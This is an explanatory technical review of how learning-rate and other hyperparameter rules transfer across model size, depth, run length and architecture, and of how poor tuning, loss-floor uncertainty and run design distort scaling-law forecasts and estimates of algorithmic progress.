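Some recent optimizers drop weight decay. MuonH takes a Muon step and then rescales each hidden matrix to its Frobenius norm at initialization, so weight decay would have almost no effect. With decay, the matrix before rescaling would be (1 − a)W − ηG, where a is the decay per step, η is the learning rate and G is the update. This equals (1 − a)(W − ηG/(1 − a)), and rescaling cancels the outer factor. Decay therefore has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 1 − a, so a decay of 0.1% per step is equivalent to raising the learning rate by about 0.1%.

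*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compared ordinary Muon with MuonH on a 208-million-parameter model trained on 10.4 billion tokens. Muon reached a loss of 2.479 with learning rate and weight decay tuned together over 25 combinations. MuonH without weight decay reached 2.475, which is practically the same, with one setting to tune instead of two.

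The study then measured how MuonH's best rate moves:

- **Run length.** The same model trained on 10.4 to 166 billion tokens, with eight learning rates at each length. The best rate followed 24.27·D^−0.320. Leaving out one length at a time and predicting its best rate gave an average error of 1.5%.
- **Batch size.** For batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens, the best rate grew as B^0.56, a little faster than the square-root rule. The lowest loss changed by at most 0.004.
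- **Depth.** With no depth correction, the best rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24, close to the fall of 1/√L that theory predicts. With the Depth-µP correction, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

Bjorck and colleagues found the same exponent of −0.32 for AdamW, with different data and a different architecture. The paper suggests that it may be universal. The match is encouraging, but this measurement used a single model size and 50 to 800 tokens per parameter, so most of its runs were heavily overtrained. Theory does not predict the exponent for Muon either. In a simplified memory task, *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) balances the speed of early learning against late oscillation by making the learning rate fall as 1/T, where T is the length of training. For a run 100 times longer, this makes the rate 100 times lower, while the measured law makes it 4.4 times lower.

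The depth result corrects an earlier claim that MuonH needs no depth rule, and it agrees with the depth rule for AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer* reached the same rule for ordinary Muon by a different route, multiplying each block's output by 1/L and leaving the rate unchanged. The paper reporting the MuonH test gives the training budget both as 10.4 billion tokens and as 50 tokens per parameter. The 10.4 billion figure seems right. At 50 tokens per parameter, the largest model would have trained on 18 times as many tokens, and the run-length law would have lowered its best rate by a factor of 2.5.

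The researchers combined the rules, tuned the learning rate once at 208 million parameters, and used it for models of up to 3.8 billion. The largest model needed 1.58 times less compute than a Muon baseline to reach the same loss. But the baseline was corrected for width, depth and weight decay and not for run length, so by the run-length rule its learning rate was about 2.5 times too high at the largest size. Some of the saving therefore comes from the baseline's missing correction, and the 1.58 figure is weak evidence about the effect of fixed weight sizes themselves. Without any of the transfer rules, MuonH needed about 1.4 times the baseline's compute.

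### Normalized transformers

The normalized transformer, or nGPT, rescales the rows or columns of each weight matrix to length 1 before every step, and each token's vector to length 1 after every block. Trainable scale factors restore the flexibility that this removes. Shigida and colleagues trained these models with Adam, no weight decay and no warmup. Rescaling partly replaces weight decay, because each update lengthens the weights slightly and rescaling them then shrinks the contribution of all earlier updates. Without weight decay, the learning rate alone controls how fast old updates fade.

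nGPT's original settings did not transfer across width. With 12 layers and 21 billion tokens, the best rate moved as the model went from 8 to 40 attention heads, or from 0.26 to 3.2 billion parameters. The repaired version, called νGPT, scales the hidden and output learning rates as n^(−3/4) and the embedding rate as n^(−1/2). The embedding rule differs from µP's constant rate because a vector of length 1 has entries of about 1/√n, so steps of a fixed size would eventually swamp them.

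The exponent of 3/4 comes from measuring how well the updates line up with a layer's inputs. µP's 1/n rule assumes that all n changes point the same way. If they were unrelated, 1/√n would be enough. Shigida and colleagues found strong alignment early in training and an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.6 late in training. The average exponent was close to 3/4 when they gave more weight to the steps where the loss fell most. They acknowledge that this weighting is not obviously the right one, and they chose 3/4 partly because it made the transfer nearly perfect. µP's 1/n rule still transferred decently, though the best base rate rose slowly with width. For the fivefold increase in width, µP lowers the rate by a factor of 5 and νGPT by a factor of 3.3.

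Transfer across depth needed less correction. The original nGPT already transferred fairly well from 8 to 128 layers, and νGPT, which initializes each block's multiplier in proportion to 1/L, was a little more stable. Adding the Depth-µP correction to the learning rate made transfer worse, the opposite of the MuonH result. This is probably because nGPT's block multipliers are trainable. In the original version, their values at the end of training were roughly proportional to 1/√L, although this scaling had not been imposed.

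Both sweeps behind the run-length exponent of −1/3 were run without the run-length correction. The first used a single model with 12 layers and 12 heads. The second, at 20 tokens per parameter, made the models larger by adding heads and kept the width correction. The second sweep matters more in practice because width and run length normally grow together, so the two corrections could have interfered with each other, but they did not. All the runs used a batch size of 262,000 tokens, so the batch-size rule remains untested for these models.

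### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small feedforward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the parameter count grow in ways that µP's width and depth rules do not cover. A developer can add experts that any one token rarely uses, or divide the part each token uses into more, smaller experts.

In the MuonH study, the best learning rate for mixture-of-experts models changed little with the total number of parameters or the number of active experts per token. With 208 million active parameters and four active experts per token, raising the total from 208 million to 3.3 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.224, while the best learning rate stayed between 0.012 and 0.016. With 2 to 64 active experts, it stayed between 0.012 and 0.014. The dense model's best learning rate was about 0.0155. A developer can therefore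 apply the size rules to the active parameters and mostly ignore the inactive ones.

The number of active experts affects the size of the layer's output. If k experts produce unrelated outputs of the same size, their average is smaller than each one by a factor of √k. Weighting each expert by the square root of its usual weight keeps the size constant, much as µP does for width. This lowered the loss at every k, by up to 0.018, and the best learning rate hardly changed.

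All these sweeps used one small active size, so they leave the width, depth and run-length rules mostly untested for mixture-of-experts models. When the researchers scaled up a mixture-of-experts series with the transferred learning rate, training stayed stable up to 13.3 billion total parameters, but a stable run can still have a learning rate that is too low or too high. The result may also depend on the optimizer. An expert that receives one token in 32 gets noisier gradients, but MuonH gives each matrix an update of fixed relative size regardless of its gradients. The effect of weight decay is also unclear, since MuonH removes it and Apte's experiments with Muon tried only one value.

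### Diffusion language models

Longer runs also need larger batches in the diffusion models of von Rütte and colleagues. Their exponent of 0.82 means that a run with ten times as many tokens needs a batch 6.6 times as large and only 1.5 times as many steps, though the exponent may be too high because they trained without learning-rate decay.

There is much less evidence on the learning rate. The two model sizes in the decay comparison differ by a factor of only 3.4, too narrow a range to establish a width or depth rule. A developer of a large diffusion model could use µP's width rule with some confidence, because its derivation depends on the network and the optimizer, not the training task. The run-length exponent is riskier to reuse because it depends on gradient noise, which is higher in diffusion models.

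## What poor tuning does to loss-scaling laws and forecasts

Loss-scaling laws have no term for settings such as the learning rate, so the extra loss from poor tuning gets fitted as an effect of model size N or token count D. The direction of the error depends on which runs were poorly tuned.

### How a tuning error bends the curve

In an example with invented numbers, the loss above its floor (the part no model can remove) falls by 30% for every tenfold increase in compute when each run uses the best settings. A team does three training runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, fits a power law to the loss above the floor, and predicts the loss of a run with 1 million units.

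| Compute | Best settings | Small runs badly tuned | Large runs badly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Fitted fall per tenfold compute | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Predicted at 1 million | 0.118 | 0.092 | 0.183 |

When the small runs are badly tuned, the forecast loss for the large run is too low, even though every measured loss is either too high or exactly right. The error shrinks from 20% to 4% as the runs grow, which makes the fitted curve too steep. The large run would need almost five times the planned compute to reach the predicted loss. When the large runs are badly tuned instead, the curve is too flat, and a well-tuned run could reach the predicted loss with about a seventeenth of the planned compute.

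Both errors occur in practice. Kaplan's fixed warmup and batch size mainly hurt small models. Copying a short run's learning rate to longer runs hurts the longer runs, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues' fits had a higher loss floor with copied learning rates.

Lourie and colleagues work out how far an error at one scale moves the forecast. In a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, the prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, and run j has the weight

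h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_k − ū)²

Here K is the number of runs, u_j is the log of run j's compute, ū is the average of these logs and u* is the log of the target's compute. In the invented example the weights are −2.2, 0.3 and 2.8. If the loss above the floor is 1% too high in the smallest run, the forecast falls by about 2.2%, and the same error in the largest run raises it by about 2.8%. The weights add up to 1, so if the loss above the floor is 5% too high in every run, the forecast is also 5% too high but the slope is still right. The slope is wrong only when the size of the tuning error changes with scale.

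### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues measured how the tuning error changes with scale. They trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on 32 tokens per parameter. At each size they drew random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate (from 0.00001 to 0.1), weight decay (from 0.0001 to 1) and batch size. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at the next two and 64 at the largest. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the best losses of the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters, and used it to predict the best losses of the larger models.

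With 4 hyperparameter combinations per model size, the losses showed no scaling law. With 16, the pattern was still too noisy to fit reliably. With 64, there was a clear law, but it extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. A law fitted to the full search predicted the best loss at 268 million parameters with an error of about 0.0045 bits per character. At four to five characters per token, that is about 0.01 nats per token, the usual unit of loss.

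Small models need this much searching because good settings are rare for them. The share of random combinations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of including at least one such combination at 4 million parameters and a 73% chance at 134 million. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%. A study that uses the same small number of tries at every size will therefore tend to tune its smallest models worst, which makes the curve too steep.

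These percentages depend on the search ranges, which were very wide. The standard of 0.1 bits per character is also loose, since it is about 0.3 in loss per token and much smaller differences matter for a 1-billion-parameter model. The trend with size is better evidence than the percentages.

Lourie and colleagues also estimate how fast a random search closes the gap to the best loss. Near the optimum, the loss rises roughly as the square of the distance from the best settings. Usually only a few directions matter, where a direction can be one setting or a combination of several, and γ is the number of directions that do. The chance that a random combination lands within a loss gap g of the optimum is then proportional to g^(γ/2). The best of M tries has a gap of about the size at which this chance equals 1/M, which gives

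expected gap ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Quadrupling the number of tries cuts the gap by a factor of 4 when γ = 2 and by a factor of 16 when γ = 1. In their worked example, 100 tries at γ = 2 do as well as about 14 at γ = 1 or 858 at γ = 3. They found that γ falls to about 1 as models get larger, while more training data affects it much less.

The formula leaves out random variation between runs, and it counts only tries that land in the region where the squared approximation holds. Lourie and colleagues estimate that, for fully trained models, this region contains the best 8% of tries at 4 million parameters and the best half at 134 million. At 4 million parameters, only about 20 of 256 tries would count.

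The search still takes relatively little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows as the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes uses about a third of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run.

Other choices mattered less for whether a law appeared, though some greatly affected its accuracy. Decaying the learning rate cut the squared error of the extrapolation by 98%, and choosing the best settings separately for each token budget cut it by half. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This is compatible with the work on the Kaplan–Chinchilla discrepancy, where counting the last layer's compute changed the exponent a lot, because a law can predict the loss well while giving the wrong split between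 parameters and tokens.

These results are reassuring for large runs, although Lourie and colleagues' models are much smaller than frontier models. But making up for a given loss penalty takes more compute at large scale because the loss curve is flatter there, as the estimate for Llama's learning rate showed.

A comparison of two methods at 10 million parameters, with only a handful of settings tried for each, may mostly reflect which method got the better settings. Lourie and colleagues tried to correct for this by modeling how the loss depends on both settings and scale. Even the best of these models had a typical error of 0.08 bits per character at 268 million parameters, about 18 times the error of the scaling law for well-tuned runs. So far, nobody has a dependable way to correct for poor tuning after the runs are finished.

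### The loss floor is the weakest part of the fit

Long extrapolations can be wrong even after thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to independent samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The fits agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales, because the samples gave very different estimates of the floor. At small scale the floor is a modest part of the loss, and many combinations of floor and slope fit almost equally well. At large enough scale, the other terms shrink toward zero and the prediction is mostly the floor.

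The choice of loss floor in a fitted scaling law can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalize a block's input (pre-norm, now the usual design) with ones that normalize after adding the block's output (post-norm). Pre-norm was better across the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and post-norm came out ahead. When they fitted one shared floor to the same measurements, pre-norm stayed ahead. They trust the ranking near the data, and they also count it against post-norm that it was harder to tune.

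### The form of the law

Once runs are well tuned, the choice of formula can become the larger source of error. Videau and colleagues tested the Chinchilla form by estimating the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of more data (D) changes with model size (N). It is zero for any law that adds separate terms for N and D, but in the measured losses it was nonzero across the grid of model and data sizes and mostly negative, so extra data usually helped larger models more. The Chinchilla law therefore did well in the middle of the grid and badly at the corners, where a small model trains on a lot of text or a large one on little. Their Skaling law, which raises the sum of the two terms to a power k, removes most of this error.

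Ajroldi and colleagues, a different group, also tested both laws. They fitted them to the best loss at each size and token budget for models of up to 983 million parameters, then predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0174 for the Chinchilla form and 0.0056 for Skaling. By their fitted curve of loss against compute, an error of 0.0174 at that size is equivalent to misjudging compute by a little over 20%, and 0.0056 by about 7%. The fitted k was 0.41, inside the range of 0.31 to 0.45 that Videau and colleagues found on their two main grids. But the test model was less than twice the size of the largest fitted one, so the result is weak evidence about extrapolating a thousandfold.

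The coupling also varies between sets of runs. On the original Chinchilla runs and on a set of models trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and Skaling did no better than the Chinchilla law. The best number of tokens per parameter fell with compute on one grid and rose on the other.

Skaling doesn't determine the floor reliably. Switching from the Chinchilla form lowered the fitted floor from 1.75 to 1.14 on one grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the other. Videau and colleagues don't take the near-zero value literally. A smaller k makes the loss fall more slowly at large scale, and a higher floor does much the same. The runs were too small to separate the two, so the data determine only their combined effect. In Ajroldi and colleagues' Skaling fit, the floor is 1.03 with a standard error of 0.087. At 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the fitted formula predicts that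 ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 0.06, which is less than the standard error of the floor.

### Runs that all have the same proportions

A fit can also go wrong because of which runs it includes. Many studies train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, usually about 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why that design cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of data. If D = kN in every run, where k is now the ratio of tokens to parameters, the Chinchilla law becomes

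L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

The fitted exponents α and β are usually close to each other. If they are equal, the law reduces to

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))·N^(−α)

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. Any increase in A can be offset by a decrease in B.

In an invented example, two fits have both exponents at 0.35. One has A = 500 and B = 1,500, and the other has A = 850 and B = 500. Their loss predictions are practically identical at 20 tokens per parameter, but differ by 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and 100 tokens per parameter.

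The problem is milder but remains when the exponents differ slightly. Kricheli and colleagues prove that the condition number for A and B, a standard measure of instability, grows like 1/(α − β)² as the exponents approach each other.

They then trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five text collections. One design used 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 dataset sizes, so its ratios varied much more. The narrow design fitted its own runs better but did worse on held-out runs, with a typical error of 0.237 against 0.156. The grid did better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On the Wikipedia collection, the narrow design implied that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.36, while the grid implied C^0.68. That gap is larger than the one between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents, and it comes from the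 choice of runs.

The 97.3% figure makes this look more settled than it is. The comparisons reuse the same trained models and differ mainly in the random starting points of the curve fitting. The models are in the size range where Lourie and colleagues found tuning hardest, and Kricheli and colleagues trained all of them with one recipe. When they reanalyzed public sets of runs, many with larger models, the spread-out designs won only about half of the comparisons at their usual threshold. The algebra holds at any size, but it is unclear how large the resulting error is for billion-parameter models.

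They also propose a test that needs only the planned ratios of tokens to parameters and a rough value of β. Of 24 published designs, 11 pass. Chinchilla's design passes easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. The MiniCPM study's design fails, with ratios from 10 to 60, which is another reason to doubt its estimate of 192 tokens per parameter. A design that fails is still usable, but it gives a poor estimate of the split between model size and data. To fix this, they suggest that a team with 20 runs train half at 20 tokens per parameter and half at 400.

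Videau and colleagues suggest a layout that needs even less compute. They train the smallest models on many token budgets and all sizes on the smallest budgets, which takes five to ten times less compute than the full grid. Fitted to these runs alone, Skaling predicted the largest runs on their grid to within 1.2% on average, while the Chinchilla law was off by 14.6%. The layout relies heavily on small models and short runs, so it needs the careful tuning that Lourie and colleagues call for. Videau and colleagues, whose smallest model had 134 million parameters, avoided much of the search by taking learning rates and batch sizes from Step Law.

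### How often studies report what they did

Readers often can't tell whether a published law has any of these problems. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 fitted a quantitative law, 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 released analysis code and 17 released their measurements or models. Only 13 trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and most did not meaningfully check their law.

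They also refitted the Chinchilla law to their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, changing one choice at a time. The fitted law varied dramatically with how they set the learning rate. Using 0.001 for every model, the best rate for the largest ones, gave the law that fitted its own data most closely. Using 0.004 for every model, the best rate for the smallest ones, gave the law closest to Chinchilla's published one. So neither a close fit nor agreement with a published result is good evidence that the runs were well tuned.

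The fitted optimal number of tokens per parameter also depended on which runs were included in the fit. When Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large compute was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22.

### What a forecast from compute extrapolates

Loss-scaling laws describe well-tuned runs, so a forecast of loss from compute predicts the best loss available at that compute. It does not predict whether the developer will find the right settings on the first attempt. The forecast also depends on the loss floor, the value that loss approaches as compute grows, and small runs give little information about that value.

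Forecasts are safer if every future model keeps the same tokens per parameter, because the forecaster then needs only the combined coefficient, which runs at one ratio do determine. Videau and colleagues compared this approach with the full laws by holding out the 112 largest-compute runs of a public set. Separate power laws in compute, one for each ratio, had an average error of 0.99%, compared with 0.60% for Skaling and 2.34% for the Chinchilla law. Between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, the power laws were the most accurate, with an error of 0.77%. A simple power law may work well for forecasting the loss of the next model in a series, but it can't predict the loss if developers start to overtrain small models.

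### Algorithmic progress against an undertuned baseline

Many forecasts also include algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Researchers often estimate it by comparing how much compute an older and a newer method need to reach the same loss. If they tune the new method carefully but run the old one with copied settings, they count the old method's tuning error as progress.

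If a poor learning rate makes the old method's loss 0.05 too high at 1 billion parameters, then by the refitted Chinchilla law a new method with no real advantage would look about 1.5 times more efficient. Multiplying five such comparisons together would give a false gain of 7.6 times. A similar error may have affected the comparison of MuonH with a Muon baseline that had no correction for run length.

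Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining efficiency improved 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later removed key innovations one at a time in small runs and found that they accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. It credits other published innovations with less than another 10-fold gain, so the total at small compute is under 100-fold. The paper attributes the rest to some algorithms helping much more at large scale, and its scaling experiments support this. Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5 times a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5 times a year. Five more years at those rates would give gains of about 94 and 8 times.

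Poor tuning could distort both sides of that comparison. Small runs are the most sensitive to settings, so a small-scale test of an innovation is noisy unless researchers retune both with and without it. An old model's published result may also reflect bad settings that a developer today would avoid. Better rules for choosing settings are a real improvement over what developers did in 2020, but they should not be credited to a new architecture introduced at the same time. The study concludes that efficiency measures depend strongly on the reference point.

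### Experiments use compute too

Forecasts often count only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The $500 million excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for final runs. The rest of the $5 billion paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other AI labs.

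Part of the reason is that small-scale results transfer poorly to large scale. Epoch AI notes that testing whether an algorithm scales well takes a lot of compute, and Lourie and colleagues argue that researchers turned to large experiments because small ones seemed unreliable. If better tuning made small experiments trustworthy, some of that spending would be unnecessary. The estimates don't separate hyperparameter searches from other experiments, so the amount is unknown.

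Final-run compute can therefore be a misleading measure of a lab's effort. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for developing GPT-5 overall, since OpenAI's projected research and development spending on compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. Final-run compute can also mislead about competitors, because a developer who learns good settings and methods from others can skip much of the search and match a model for a fraction of its original cost.

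### From loss to capability

To turn a loss forecast into a forecast of what the model can do, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. Their own small models fitted this pattern on several multiple-choice tests. So a method that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the matching capabilities with less compute.

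That supports comparing methods, but a forecaster can't infer from it which capabilities come with which loss. The relationship between loss and capability differs between tasks and sometimes isn't monotonic. In an earlier study, Lourie and other colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Averages over many tasks scale more reliably. Ajroldi and colleagues found that average error on a suite of tests fell steadily with compute, except in their smallest models, which soon stopped improving.

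Loss also stops being a reliable guide to capability when the training data changes, as it usually does between generations of models. Losses on different collections of text can't be compared directly, and a cleaner collection can improve a model's abilities without changing the loss law for the old one. Even with the same data, a lower loss may not mean better results after fine-tuning, as Han and colleagues' weight decay experiments showed. Developers now put much of their effort into training after pretraining, which no pretraining loss law covers.
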